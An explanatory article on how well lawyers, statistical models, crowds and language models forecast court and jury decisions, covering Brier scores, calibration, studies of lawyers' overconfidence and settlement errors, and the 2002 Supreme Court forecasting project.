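# How well people and machines forecast the decisions of judges and juries

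## What is forecast and how forecasts are scored

Judicial forecasting means estimating how a court will rule before it does. Lawyers do it whenever they advise a client to settle or to fight on. In 1897 the American jurist Oliver Wendell Holmes Jr. described the law itself as a set of prophecies about what courts will do. Researchers have used computational methods to study judges' votes since the 1940s and 1950s (Stiglitz 2026, *The Predictable Court*). Online crowds, betting markets and large language models now forecast some of the same decisions. Many of these forecasts are dated and numerical, so anyone can check them once the court has ruled.

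To evaluate forecasts fairly, we need to know what they predict, since a jury's verdict and a Supreme Court justice's vote are different outcomes. We also need to check the probabilities a forecaster states, because they can be unreliable even when the forecaster is right most of the time.

### Who decides

In a trial court, either one judge or a jury decides the case. US federal trial juries have 6 to 12 members, according to U.S. Courts' *Types of Juries*. In a criminal case, the jury decides whether the government has proved guilt beyond a reasonable doubt. In a civil case, usually a dispute over money, the plaintiff (the side that sues) only has to show that its claim is more likely true than not, so evidence too weak for a criminal conviction can still be enough to win a civil case.

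Jury size and voting rules vary too. A federal criminal jury has twelve members, who must all agree to convict (*Learn About Jury Service*). In civil cases in Arizona's superior court, six of the eight jurors are enough for a verdict, according to AZ Court Help, a public information site. *Supreme Court will decide whether criminal cases must have 12 jurors* (Sherman, 2026) reports that Florida uses six jurors in every criminal case that does not involve the death penalty, and that five other states use six in some criminal trials. The US Supreme Court will hear a challenge to Florida's practice on January 13, 2027, according to its docket (*No. 25-6623*). These rules determine what a forecaster is predicting, such as whether six of eight jurors will agree or whether all twelve will.

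A jury hears one case, deliberates in private and disbands, so it has no past verdicts for a forecaster to study. Judges leave a record of decisions that forecasters can use. On appeal, a panel of judges, usually three in the federal courts, reviews whether the trial court got the law right. The nine justices of the Supreme Court, the highest court, choose their own cases, decide fifty to sixty of them in a typical recent term (the working year that starts each October) and reverse the lower court more often than not.

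### What can be forecast, and when

The simplest thing to forecast is which side wins. In a court with several judges, one can also forecast each judge's vote, and a forecaster can get most of the votes right but the case wrong. Suppose nine justices affirm a decision 5–4. A forecaster who expected a 5–4 reversal and misjudged one justice has eight of the nine votes right but the wrong outcome. If the justices instead reverse 5–4, a forecaster who expected a unanimous reversal has the right outcome but only five correct votes. Published records mix case-level and vote-level figures, so it matters which kind a number is.

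Damages are harder to handle because a sum of money is not a yes-or-no event. Forecasters can turn it into one by asking, for example, whether the jury will award more than a million dollars. They can also forecast whether the parties will settle, as most do. The possibility of settlement complicates every other forecast made early in a dispute. If a lawyer gives a client a 70% chance of winning at trial, that forecast applies only if there is a trial, so it cannot be scored if the parties settle.

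Forecasters have more information the later they make their forecast. When a case is filed, they have the complaint and perhaps the judge's name. Before argument in an appeal, they also have the lower court's ruling and both sides' written briefs. Oral argument, where the judges question the lawyers, adds clues about which judges doubt which arguments. Just before the decision, forecasters may also have press commentary and the court's other recent rulings, and they can consider how long the court has taken, since a divided court may take longer. Stiglitz, a Cornell law professor, built a model that makes its final forecast as argument ends. Players of FantasySCOTUS, a website that collects predictions of Supreme Court votes, can wait until just before the ruling, so their results and the model's are not strictly comparable, as Stiglitz acknowledges.

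A related problem in testing models on old cases is leakage, which occurs when the inputs or training data include information that nobody would have had before the decision. The date of the ruling is one example. Leakage also occurs when researchers randomly split cases from one term between training and test sets, because the model can then learn how the court tended to rule that term from cases decided alongside the ones it has to predict.

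### Accuracy and the Brier score

Accuracy is the share of yes-or-no predictions that are correct. It means little without the base rate, which is how often the outcome occurs across all cases of that kind. If a court reverses 70% of the decisions it reviews, a person who knows no law can reach 70% accuracy by predicting "reverse" every time.

A probability forecast, such as an 80% chance that the plaintiff will win, gives more information than a plain prediction that the plaintiff will win. Probability forecasts are judged on calibration and resolution, and a forecaster can have either without the other. Calibration is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 70% of the events given a 70% chance happen. Resolution is how far the probabilities separate the cases that end one way from the cases that end the other.

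The standard way to put both into one figure comes from the weather service. Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau proposed it in 1950 for forecasts of rain, and the modern version for yes-or-no events is

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pₙ − yₙ)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, pₙ is the probability stated in case n, and yₙ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The score is the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, so lower is better. A forecaster who is certain and right every time scores 0, one who always says 50% scores 0.25, and one who is certain and wrong every time scores 1. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) summed over both outcomes, rain and no rain, which doubles every score and gives a scale from 0 to 2 that some authors still use.

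Brier wanted a score that forecasters could not game. Suppose a lawyer believes that the chance of winning is q but states p. The score the lawyer should expect is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term does not depend on what the lawyer states, and (p − q)² is zero only when p equals q, so the lawyer always gets the best expected score by stating their real belief. Brier wrote that anyone who hopes to beat the system with only zeros and ones "is fooling nobody but himself". For example, a lawyer who believes 70% and states 70% has an expected score of 0.21, and rounding up to 100% worsens it to 0.30.

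### Ten invented cases

Suppose two lawyers forecast the plaintiff's chances in ten civil trials, of which the plaintiff wins six. Ames knows only the base rate and forecasts 60% every time. Bell reads the files and forecasts 90% in five cases, of which the plaintiff wins four, and 10% in the other five, of which the plaintiff wins two.

| Cases | Winner | Ames | Squared gap | Bell | Squared gap |
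|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Plaintiff | 60% | 0.16 | 90% | 0.01 |
| 5 | Defendant | 60% | 0.36 | 90% | 0.81 |
| 6–7 | Plaintiff | 60% | 0.16 | 10% | 0.81 |
| 8–10 | Defendant | 60% | 0.36 | 10% | 0.01 |
| Average of all ten | | | 0.24 | | 0.25 |

Ames is perfectly calibrated but can't help a client judge whether a particular case is a good one. Bell can tell stronger cases from weaker ones, yet scores slightly worse than Ames.

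The reason becomes visible when one splits the score into parts, as the meteorologist Allan Murphy did in 1973. Group the forecasts by stated probability. Let wₖ be the share of forecasts in group k, pₖ the probability stated there, qₖ the frequency with which the event happened in that group, and ȳ the base rate over all the cases. By the algebra above, each group contributes (pₖ − qₖ)² + qₖ(1 − qₖ). The average of the qₖ(1 − qₖ) terms equals ȳ(1 − ȳ) minus the spread of the group frequencies around the base rate. Put together, following the short derivation in *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), this gives

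Brier score = Σ wₖ(pₖ − qₖ)² − Σ wₖ(qₖ − ȳ)² + ȳ(1 − ȳ)

or, in words, calibration error minus resolution plus outcome uncertainty. (Meteorologists call the calibration term "reliability".) The sum is exact when everyone in a group has the same stated probability. If a group lumps together 71% and 78%, the parts may not add up exactly to the score.

Ames's calibration error and resolution are both zero, so the score equals the outcome uncertainty, 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Bell's calibration error is 0.05, because the 90% forecasts should have been 80% and the 10% forecasts should have been 40%. Bell's resolution is 0.04, so the total is 0.05 − 0.04 + 0.24 = 0.25. Overconfidence raised Bell's score by slightly more than resolution lowered it. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (Siegert, 2013) defines a useful forecast as one that scores below the outcome uncertainty, and Bell's score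 is slightly above it.

Statistical methods can in principle correct Bell's calibration error afterwards, but they cannot improve resolution, as the weather scientists Zhu and Ebert point out. Replacing every 90% of Bell's with 80% and every 10% with 40% lowers the score from 0.25 to 0.20. No such relabelling can help Ames, who has put all the cases in one group. *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* defines calibration error as the score of the original forecasts minus the score of the corrected ones (0.25 − 0.20), and resolution as the score of the base-rate forecast minus that of the corrected ones (0.24 − 0.20). The correction in this example relies on the outcomes of the same cases it improves. In practice, Bell would have to work it out from a long run of earlier cases.

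Outcome uncertainty depends on the cases, not the forecaster. It is 0.25 where each side wins half the time and 0.16 where one side wins 80% of the time. A Brier score of 0.20 is therefore better than always forecasting the base rate in the first setting and worse in the second. To compare across settings, analysts often report a skill score, which is 1 minus the ratio of the Brier score to the outcome uncertainty. Ames gets 0, Bell −0.04, and the corrected Bell about 0.17.

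### What accuracy hides

If forecasts above 50% count as predictions that the plaintiff will win and forecasts below 50% as predictions that the plaintiff will lose, Ames is right in six cases and Bell in seven. Bell would still be right in seven after the correction, or after stating 99% and 1% instead of 90% and 10%, though the more extreme forecasts would raise Bell's Brier score to 0.29. Accuracy depends only on which side of 50% each forecast falls. It therefore doesn't distinguish a careful forecaster from a reckless one, which a client needs to do when deciding whether to turn down a settlement offer.

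In the Supreme Court's 2024 term, about 65% of the justices' votes were to reverse, by Stiglitz's count. The always-reverse rule, which forecasts a reversal every time, is about 65% accurate on those votes whether it gives each reversal a probability of 100% or 65%. Its Brier score is 0.35 at 100% and about 0.23 at 65%. Earlier attempts to predict the Court's votes reported accuracy but, as far as Stiglitz knows, never calibration.

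A calibration curve plots how often an event happened against its stated probability, so a perfectly calibrated forecaster's points lie on the diagonal. Bell's two points, 80% observed at 90% stated and 40% observed at 10% stated, form a line much flatter than the diagonal, which usually indicates overconfidence. Brier's 1950 paper has an early example of overconfidence in a set of 85 rain forecasts. When the forecasters stated 80% or more, it rained about half the time.

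Expected calibration error reduces the curve to one number. It groups the forecasts into bins by stated probability, often ten bins of equal width, and measures the gap in each bin between the average stated probability and the share of events that happened. The error is the average of these gaps, weighted by each bin's share of the forecasts. Ames scores 0 and Bell 0.20.

Language models with similar accuracy can differ widely in calibration. Nel (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested five models from late 2025, since superseded, on 300 questions from the prediction market Kalshi about sports, politics and other topics. Their accuracy ranged from 64% to 69%. But among answers given with more than 90% confidence, the share that was wrong ranged from 15% for one model to 32% for another.

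Nel's headline expected calibration errors, which range from 0.12 to 0.395, should be read with more caution. The prompt asked for the probability that the answer was "yes". GPT-5.2, which had the highest error, gave a number below 50% only once in 300 questions, although 60% of the questions resolved "no" and its yes-or-no answers were right 65% of the time. The model seems to have reported its confidence in whichever answer it had chosen. If so, scoring those numbers as probabilities of "yes" would make its calibration look far worse than it was.

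### Why calibration takes many forecasts

Measured accuracy stabilizes fairly quickly as cases accumulate. Calibration takes longer to measure because the forecasts are split among many bins, and each bin needs enough cases of its own. If a forecaster's 70% forecasts come true 70% of the time in the long run, exactly seven out of ten will come true only about 27% of the time. The observed rate in a bin of ten typically misses 70% by 14 percentage points (one standard deviation). With a hundred cases in the bin, the typical miss is still nearly 5 points.

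The expected calibration error counts gaps above and below the diagonal alike as error, so these chance misses do not cancel out. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster therefore gets a figure above zero. Sadatsafavi, Rezaeianzadeh and Sadatsafavi (2026), who work on medical prediction, give a hypothetical case in *Simple, general strategies for correcting the upward bias of calibration summaries* in which a true gap of 1 point appears as 2.5 points on average. The inflation is worst for small samples and for forecasters who are nearly calibrated, so two equally good forecasters will seem to differ if one has a shorter record.

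In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020), Roelofs, Cain and colleagues simulated forecasters with known calibration error to measure how many forecasts the usual statistics need to detect it. With fewer than 500 forecasts, the statistics reliably detected only errors above 10 percentage points. Detecting an error of 2 points took more than 10,000 forecasts.

Few records of court forecasting are that large. The Supreme Court decided fewer than sixty cases in its 2024 term. Counting votes instead of cases raises the total to about 500, but the justices hear the same arguments and often vote together, so 500 votes provide less information than 500 unrelated forecasts. Pooling ten terms yields several hundred cases but mixes courts with different members and different disputes.

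## The case for lawyers' judgment, and lawyers' record

A lawyer preparing a case for trial has questioned the witnesses and noticed which ones hesitate, has read documents that may never enter the public file, and has often faced the opposing lawyer or the judge before. A model built from court records might use only the court, the type of claim and the sum demanded.

When lawyers explain their worries about a case, they draw on this private knowledge, little of which appears in court records. In *Insightful or Wishful*, Goodman-Delahunty, Granhag and colleagues (2010) asked American trial lawyers why they might fall short of their goals in a current case. Of those who gave a reason, about 38% first mentioned the facts, such as a problem with the evidence. Another 25% first mentioned the judge or jury, 14% a witness, and 12.5% their own client, who might strike jurors as unappealing or plainly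 at fault.

Some evidence suggests that lawyers' knowledge helps them predict outcomes. In 1990 Marijke Malsch studied Dutch criminal lawyers, 90% of whom said they predicted outcomes in at least some of their cases. According to Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues, the more confident lawyers in Malsch's sample succeeded more often, and specialists were better calibrated than general practitioners.

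The frequency of settlement also counts in lawyers' favor. In *Creating Convergence*, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) estimate that around 5% of disputes entering the courts end in a trial. Two sides settle most easily when they expect roughly the same result, so frequent settlement may mean that lawyers usually forecast well enough. Tried cases are the ones in which settlement failed, so they may give a misleading picture of lawyers' skill.

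### How often 481 lawyers reached their goals

A 2010 study by Goodman-Delahunty and three fellow psychologists was then the largest test of American lawyers' forecasts in their own cases. The lawyers came from 44 states and joined at professional training seminars or by telephone. Each picked a case that looked likely to reach trial within 6 to 12 months, described the minimum result that would count as a win, and estimated the chance, from 0 to 100%, of getting that result or better. Interviewers telephoned after the expected trial date to learn the outcome. Of the 859 lawyers who gave forecasts, 481 remained in the final sample. Most of the others dropped out because courts had postponed their trials past the end of the study.

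On average the lawyers gave themselves a 64% chance of reaching their goals, and 57% of them did. The errors were larger than this 7-point gap for the lowest and highest estimates.

| Stated chance | Lawyers | Share who reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| 0–45% (average 27%) | 65 | 48% |
| 46–55% | 97 | about 50% |
| 56–65% | 65 | about 54% |
| 66–75% | 119 | about 60% |
| 76–85% | 80 | about 57% |
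| 86–100% | 55 | 70% |

(The 70% comes from a press release, UC Irvine's *Lawyers tend to be overconfident about case outcomes, study finds*. The rates marked "about" are estimates that follow from the paper's significance tests.)

Lawyers who put their chances near 50% were about right. Above that, success rates rose little with confidence, and those who said roughly 80% did barely better than those who said 60%. The most confident group still reached its goals more often than any other, though its success rate was at least 16 points below its forecasts. In the press release Elizabeth Loftus, one of the four psychologists, says that the more confident lawyers were more likely to fall short of their goals, but that is true only relative to their own forecasts.

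The lawyers were therefore poorly calibrated, and their forecasts also had little resolution. The figures imply a Brier score of about 0.27, worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by giving every case a 50% chance. Giving every case a 57% chance would have scored 0.245, but nobody could have known that percentage in advance.

Lawyers for civil plaintiffs had the largest gap between forecast and result. Their average forecast was 65%, the same as that of civil defendants' lawyers, but only 52% of the plaintiffs' lawyers reached their goals, compared with 63% of the defendants' lawyers. Prosecutors expected to succeed 73% of the time and did so 67% of the time. Criminal defense lawyers expected to succeed 50% of the time and did so 44% of the time.

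Women and men were about equally confident, at 65% and 64% on average, but 64% of the women reached their goals, compared with 55% of the men. Women who put their chances between 66% and 75% succeeded 72% of the time, about as often as they expected, while men in that range were overconfident. Both sexes were overconfident when they put their chances above 75%. The sample included only 99 women, and chance could explain the difference in overall success between women and men (p = 0.12). Malsch had also found that women were better calibrated, which makes the result somewhat more credible.

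Experience made no measurable difference. Lawyers with ten years of practice or less forecast a 65% chance of success on average and succeeded 57% of the time, while those with more than ten years forecast 63% and succeeded 55% of the time. Years in practice are a crude measure, since a veteran may have taken an unfamiliar kind of case, and senior lawyers may take on harder ones. In the Dutch study, lawyers who handled many cases a year in one field were better calibrated, but those who simply had more years of experience were not.

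Lawyers may also fail to become more cautious after missing a goal, because some remember the miss as a success. The interviewers asked each lawyer whether they had reached their minimum goal, without repeating the goal. About 66% said yes, though only 57% had. Two-thirds of the 208 lawyers who had missed their goals were pleased with the result.

In 1988 Loftus and Willem Wagenaar asked 182 lawyers, about half mainly in criminal practice and the rest in civil defense, to set a minimum goal for a case soon going to trial and estimate their chance of reaching it. These lawyers were overconfident too, especially those who had been very sure. The lawyers reported the verdicts themselves, sometimes after a reminder, so some with embarrassing results may not have replied. The researchers also asked 84 other defense lawyers to predict the study's result. Just under half expected their colleagues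 to be overconfident.

The 2010 study measured whether lawyers met their minimum goals, which is not the same as winning in court. Only 31% of the cases went to trial, while 59% settled and the rest ended in a dismissal or another ruling without a trial. A lawyer who set a goal of $200,000 and later advised the client, for good reasons, to accept $150,000 counts as having failed. Stark and Milyavsky (2019), in *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers’ Judgmental Biases in Client Representation*, add that the question did not separate the result a lawyer expected from the result the lawyer thought fair. The study is therefore a better test of what lawyers lead clients to expect than of how well they forecast verdicts. This does not excuse the lawyers' overconfidence, because they chose both the goal and the probability and could have lowered either.

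### Refused offers and trial results

A more concrete check is to compare the settlement offer that a party refused with what it got at trial. *Let's Not Make a Deal* (Kiser, Asher and McShane, 2008) did this for 2,054 California civil cases that ended in a verdict, a judge's decision or an arbitrator's award between 2002 and 2005. The 5,116 lawyers in these cases were roughly a fifth of the state's civil litigators. A party made a "decision error" if its result was no better than the other side's last proposal.

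| Result | Share of cases | Average last offer by defendant | Average last demand by plaintiff | Average award |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plaintiff erred | 61.2% | $48,700 | $565,800 | $5,700 |
| Defendant erred | 24.3% | $222,400 | $770,900 | $1,910,900 |
| Neither erred | 14.5% | $191,300 | $918,600 | $467,800 |

Plaintiffs erred two and a half times as often as defendants, but their errors cost $43,100 on average, compared with $1.14 million for defendants' errors. Part of the difference in cost is because a plaintiff who loses at trial gives up only what the defendant had offered, while a jury can award far more than the plaintiff had asked for in settlement. The definition of error also raises the plaintiffs' rate, because a plaintiff who received no offer and then won nothing counts as having erred, at a cost of zero.

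Kiser and colleagues also give a psychological explanation, which the law professor Jeffrey Rachlinski had applied to lawsuits in 1996. People tend to prefer a sure gain to a gamble, but they will gamble to avoid a sure loss. A settlement is a sure gain for the plaintiff and a sure loss for the defendant. Defendants therefore tend to hold out too long, and some then lose enormous sums.

An error in this sense can occur even when the forecast was good. Suppose a plaintiff refuses $50,000 for a one-in-four chance of winning $1 million. The gamble is worth $250,000 before costs, but three times out of four the plaintiff would have done better to accept the offer. The California figures fit this pattern. Over all the cases in the table, the average award works out at about $536,000, the average last offer at $112,000 and the average last demand at $667,000. Plaintiffs as a group therefore gained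 by refusing the offers, although most individual plaintiffs did not. Defendants as a group paid less than if they had met every demand, but more than the $389,000 that a settlement halfway between offer and demand would have cost them. These averages leave out legal fees, and a few huge awards pull them up.

Error rates were much the same in the 1980s and early 1990s. Samuel Gross and Kent Syverud found that plaintiffs in California jury trials erred 61% of the time in 1985–86 and 65% in 1990–91, while defendants erred 25% and 26% of the time. But Kiser and colleagues sampled cases back to 1964 and found that errors had become moderately more common. The share of cases in which neither side erred fell from 27% in 1964 to 14% in 2004.

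Traits of individual lawyers, such as experience, law school and firm size, explained so little that none remained in the final statistical model. The kind of case mattered more. Plaintiffs erred in 81% of medical malpractice cases and 44% of contract cases. Their error rates tended to be high in the kinds of case where lawyers often work for a contingent fee, a share of whatever the client wins. In an unpublished early version of the Goodman-Delahunty study, which Kiser and colleagues cite, lawyers on contingent fees were as confident as the others but won only 42% of their cases, against 56% overall.

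The strongest predictor of error was whether a party had served a formal offer under a California rule that makes the other side pay certain costs if it refuses and then does worse at trial. When only the defendant had served one, plaintiffs erred 83% of the time, compared with 61% when nobody had. When only the plaintiff had, the defendants' error rate rose from 22% to 46%. Kiser and colleagues suspect that the threat of extra costs provokes people to gamble. It is also possible that parties with strong cases are the ones who serve formal offers, and that their opponents give too little weight to this sign of strength.

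It is hard to tell how much lawyers are responsible for this, because clients make the final decision on a settlement. *More Than a Feelin'*, a law review article on settlement decisions, lists possible causes besides poor forecasting. Lawyers may not explain the odds clearly or urgently enough, clients may be unable or unwilling to weigh them, and lawyers may have a financial interest in continuing the case.

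Some lawyers also reject the measure. The mediator Jeff Trueman, who wrote *Why lawyers misjudge trial outcomes in mediation* (2025), reports that some whose decisions were "bad" by Kiser's standard would try the same cases again, because they define success by more than money. But when Gross and Syverud interviewed 735 lawyers about why their cases had gone to trial, only three mentioned a desire for vindication.

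### Why two sides read one file differently

In 1993 George Loewenstein, Linda Babcock and two colleagues showed that being on one side of a case changes a person's forecast. They gave 160 students the same file on a collision between a car and a motorcycle, in which the injured motorcyclist was suing for $100,000. They randomly assigned each student to be the plaintiff or the defendant and asked what a judge would award. The plaintiffs' predictions averaged $14,527 more than the defendants', a large gap given that the award was $30,560. According to Stark and Milyavsky, each side also remembered more of the arguments in its own favor and expected a judge or jury to find those arguments better. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein 1997), a review of this line of experiments, traces the bias to selective evaluation of the evidence.

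Practicing lawyers have some choice over which side they represent, so a lawyer who believes in a case may have taken it for that reason. As Spamann (2024) points out, this makes evidence from real cases hard to interpret. Zev Eigen and Yair Listokin avoided the problem by studying first-year law students who were randomly assigned to argue one side of a closely balanced appeal in a mock court. On average, the students on each side thought the law favored their own client.

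Loftus and Wagenaar suggested that lawyers need to feel and show more confidence than they should, first to attract clients and then to keep them. Lawyers presumably feel this confidence, since they also expressed it to researchers when discussing a case known by a code name. Experiments also suggest that the bias is sincere. Christoph Engel and Andreas Glöckner had students play the prosecutor or the defense lawyer in a simulated criminal case and offered them €100 for accurately predicting the ruling. The money did not reduce their bias toward their own side. According to Spamann, participants also remained biased after they had stopped playing the role and no longer had a motive to favor that side.

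Lawyers' overconfidence may begin before they have clients. *Optimistic Overconfidence* describes a survey of 629 students starting law school at the University of Illinois, who on average expected to finish their first year ahead of 75% of their classmates. Their predictions had almost no relation to their grades. The article also cites research on final-offer arbitration, in which the arbitrator must pick one side's figure. Both sides tend to be too sure that the arbitrator will pick theirs. These predictions involve no minimum goal that could complicate the results, and the two sides' true chances must add up to 100%.

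The wording of a question can also change lawyers' forecasts. In *Forecasting Trial Outcomes*, Fox and Birke (2002) ran six studies with attorneys, using personal injury, child custody and antitrust cases, to test a theory that people judge an event as more likely when a description spells out the ways it could happen. For example, a lawyer might estimate the chance that a defendant will pay nothing, then separately estimate the chances of a dismissal, a jury verdict for the defendant and a victory on appeal. The three separate estimates may add up to more than the first, though they describe the same event. The attorneys' estimates showed this bias, which also affected advice on settlement. Spelling out the ways to win made the client more likely to turn down an offer, and spelling out the ways to lose made the client more likely to accept.

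### Attempts to improve the forecasts

If people overlook the weak points in their own case, asking them to write those points down might help. Babcock and colleagues tried this in 1997 with 98 business students and the motorcycle file. Each pair had 30 minutes to settle, and each student lost $5,000 in simulated legal fees for every five minutes of delay. The students' results counted toward their course grades.

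Half of them first read a short warning that people in disputes often overlook the weaknesses in their own case, and then listed those weaknesses. Without this exercise, plaintiffs' predictions of the award were $21,783 higher than defendants' on average, and 35% of the pairs failed to settle. With it, the gap was $4,676 and only 4% failed to settle. Telling people about the bias had not worked in earlier experiments, where they expected their opponents to be biased but thought they themselves were immune.

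Stark and Milyavsky repeated the exercise online with 468 students from twelve American law schools, who played the parties' lawyers. All the sums in the file were 50% larger than before, and the most accurate students won prizes of up to $100. When students did not list weaknesses, the plaintiffs' side predicted awards $8,172 higher than the defendants' side did. This gap was smaller than in the earlier experiments and might be due to chance. It disappeared when students listed weaknesses. The students also said what settlement would be fair, and on that question the two sides differed by about $16,000 whether or not they had listed weaknesses. This supports the complaint about the "minimum goal" question. If a lawyer's goal is partly an opinion about fairness, thinking about weaknesses may not change it.

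The method did not work with practicing lawyers. Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues asked 212 of their 481 lawyers, chosen at random, to give reasons why they might fall short before they stated a probability. The average forecast was 64.3% both in this group and among the others. The two groups were equally overconfident when they gave themselves more than a 60% chance. Eighteen of the 212 declined to name any reasons. The researchers suggest that people are harder to correct when they have a real stake in a case. Trial lawyers may also already know their weak points after months on a case, so that listing them adds little, while students who have just read a 27-page file may be thinking about those points for the first time.

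A second opinion improves lawyers' forecasts, but they make poor use of it. Jacobson, Dobbs‐Marsh and colleagues (2011), in *Predicting Civil Jury Verdicts*, had pairs of experienced trial attorneys and pairs of law students estimate the results of real jury trials. Seeing a partner's estimate made both groups more accurate, but both gave it too little weight, the attorneys even more so than the students. Accuracy also improved when partners had to agree on a joint figure, and most of that gain remained when they returned to individual estimates. Averaging the estimates of larger groups was more accurate still, though the first extra person brought the largest gain.

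Averaging should help most when lawyers' estimates for the same case differ widely, as they often do in the model that Belitz, Engert and Michl present in *Do Lawyers Know Uncertainty when They See It?* They attribute legal uncertainty to random errors that judges and lawyers make in working out what the law requires. In the model, each lawyer's estimate closely follows their own view of how the case should be decided. Averaging several lawyers' estimates would cancel some of these errors.

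Training in settling disputes may also help. Kiser and colleagues collected 369 cases from 1985 to 2006 in which one side's lawyer also worked as a mediator. Plaintiffs with such lawyers erred 48.5% of the time, compared with 61.2% in the main sample. Defendants with such lawyers erred 21.5% of the time, compared with 24.3%, a difference that chance could explain. The samples cover different years, and lawyers who mediate may take different cases or settle more of the weak ones, so the training may not be the cause.

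Lawyers may also forecast better when they have no client in the case. In a program in the federal courts of Northern California, a neutral expert assessed disputes early, and the parties' lawyers reported revising their views of the merits afterward. So outsiders can change lawyers' minds, but their reports do not show that the revised views were more accurate.

*Doctors & Juries*, a review of three decades of jury research, found that physicians win nearly all the malpractice trials that independent expert reviewers think they should win, and about half of those the reviewers think they should lose. The reviewers' opinions separate the cases much better than the lawyers' stated chances did in the 2010 study, where success ranged from 48% to 70%. The comparison is loose, because the reviewers judged who deserved to win, not who would, and considered only one type of lawsuit. A more direct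 test came in 2002, when legal experts and a statistical model forecast the same Supreme Court decisions.

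## The case for simple statistical models

People who favor statistical models argue that a few general facts about a case, weighed the same way every time, predict its result better than an expert's close reading. The model usually has far less information than the expert, but it is supposed to be more consistent. One striking fact or famous precedent can dominate an expert's view of a case, and experts who study the leading cases may lose sight of how courts rule in ordinary ones. A formula gives every past case the same weight. In other fields, researchers have usually found simple rules at least as accurate as expert judgment.

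In 2002 two political scientists, Andrew Martin and Kevin Quinn, and two law professors, Theodore Ruger and Pauline Kim, set out to forecast every Supreme Court case argued in the term that began that October. A statistical model and a panel of legal experts would forecast each case separately, and the team would post all the forecasts online before the justices heard argument. *The supreme court forecasting project* (Ruger, Kim and colleagues, 2004) presented the results to lawyers. The same team's *Competing Approaches to Predicting Supreme Court Decision Making* (Martin, Quinn and colleagues) presented them to political scientists, and a journal printed it with four replies.

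### Six facts and eleven trees

The same nine justices had sat together since 1994 and had decided 628 cases. For each case the researchers recorded six facts that anyone could know before oral argument:

- the federal circuit (a regional appeals court) from which the case came
- the issue area, such as civil rights or criminal procedure
- the type of petitioner, the party that asked the Court to take the case, such as an employer or the United States
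- the type of respondent, the party on the other side
- whether the lower court's ruling was liberal or conservative
- whether the petitioner argued that a law or practice was unconstitutional

The researchers chose these six facts because they were easy to get and plausibly related to the outcome. They did not draw the list from a theory of judging, and none of the facts concerns precedent or the wording of a statute.

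They built classification trees from these data. A classification tree splits past cases into groups by a series of simple tests, such as whether the lower court's ruling was liberal, and predicts the more common outcome in each final group. Two of the model's eleven trees predicted whether the Court would be unanimous, one for a liberal result and one for a conservative result. If only one of the two predicted unanimity, its prediction was the forecast. Otherwise the other nine trees, one for each justice, predicted the individual votes. Some justices' trees used other justices' predicted votes as inputs.

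The tree for Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, who often cast the deciding vote, was short. It forecast that she would vote to reverse if the lower court's ruling was liberal, and to affirm if the ruling was conservative and came from the Second, Third, D.C. or Federal Circuit. For conservative rulings from other circuits, the forecast depended on whether the respondent was the United States, and then on the subject of the case.

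Two cases about affirmative action at the University of Michigan show how coarse the tree was. *Grutter v. Bollinger* concerned the law school and *Gratz v. Bollinger* undergraduate admissions. The cases were identical on the six facts, so the tree forecast that O'Connor would vote to reverse in both. She did in *Gratz*, but in *Grutter* she wrote the opinion upholding the law school's program.

### Eighty-three experts

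The panel had 71 academics and 12 appellate lawyers. Thirty-eight of them had clerked for a Supreme Court justice and five were or had been law school deans. Each expert forecast no more than three cases, all in their own field, and the researchers tried to get three experts for every case. They sent each expert the lower court's opinion and references to the briefs, and the experts could consult anything else they liked. Experts on the same case did not discuss it. They had to answer "affirm" or "reverse" for the Court and for each justice. This allowed a direct comparison with the model but left out the partial and narrow rulings that matter to lawyers.

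The Court heard 76 cases that term. The researchers left out eight, most of them because the Court dismissed the case, split evenly or ruled too ambiguously to code.

| | Model | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Cases, counting each expert's forecast | 75.0% (51 of 68) | 59.1% (101 of 171) |
| Cases, taking the majority of the experts | 75.0% (51 of 68) | 65.6% (40 of 61) |
| Justices' votes | 66.7% (400 of 600) | 67.9% (1,015 of 1,494) |

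The first row is the famous result. Chance would rarely produce a gap that large (p = 0.025), but the test treats the 171 forecasts as independent, even though experts tend to make the same mistakes on the same case. The second row is a fairer comparison because it counts each case once, but it omits seven cases in which only two experts answered and they disagreed. Martin and colleagues estimate that a third opinion in those cases would have brought the experts' score to 64.7%, and chance could easily explain the model's lead over that score (p = 0.26). Counting the seven as wrong would lower the experts' score to 58.8%.

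The article gives no separate scores for academics and practicing lawyers. If the 12 lawyers each made as many forecasts as the other experts did, they made about 25 in total, too few to detect any but a very large difference between the groups.

The model and the experts were equally good at predicting votes, but the model was much better at predicting winners because the votes it got right were more often decisive. The experts were best at predicting the most liberal and most conservative justices, whose votes seldom decide a close case, and worst at predicting O'Connor. The model did much better than the experts with O'Connor, and also better with Justice Anthony Kennedy and Chief Justice William Rehnquist.

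Because of a software error, the forecasts first posted on the project's website did not match what the trees implied. The researchers corrected them, and the 75% refers to the corrected forecasts. This probably matters little because the trees themselves did not change, but it makes the result slightly less than a pure test of forecasts made on the record.

### Where legal knowledge helped

The model's lead varied greatly by subject. Sherry (2004), in *What's Law Got to Do With It?*, one of the four replies, lists the share of votes that each side got right for every justice. These are some of the figures for the two subjects with the largest contrast:

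| Justice | Economic activity: model | Economic activity: experts | Judicial power: model | Judicial power: experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalia | 75% | 49% | 38% | 68% |
| Rehnquist | 81% | 51% | 75% | 84% |
| O'Connor | 87% | 56% | 38% | 68% |
| Breyer | 60% | 70% | 13% | 84% |
| Ginsburg | 63% | 59% | 13% | 95% |

"Judicial power" cases concern technical questions about courts' authority and procedure. *Breuer v. Jim's Concrete*, for example, was about whether a defendant could move a lawsuit from state to federal court. All three experts correctly predicted that the Court would affirm 9–0, while the model predicted a 5–4 reversal. The wording of a statute probably settles such cases more often than politics does, and the model had no information about the wording. But with only eight judicial power cases and sixteen economic ones, a few unusual cases could shift these percentages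 a lot.

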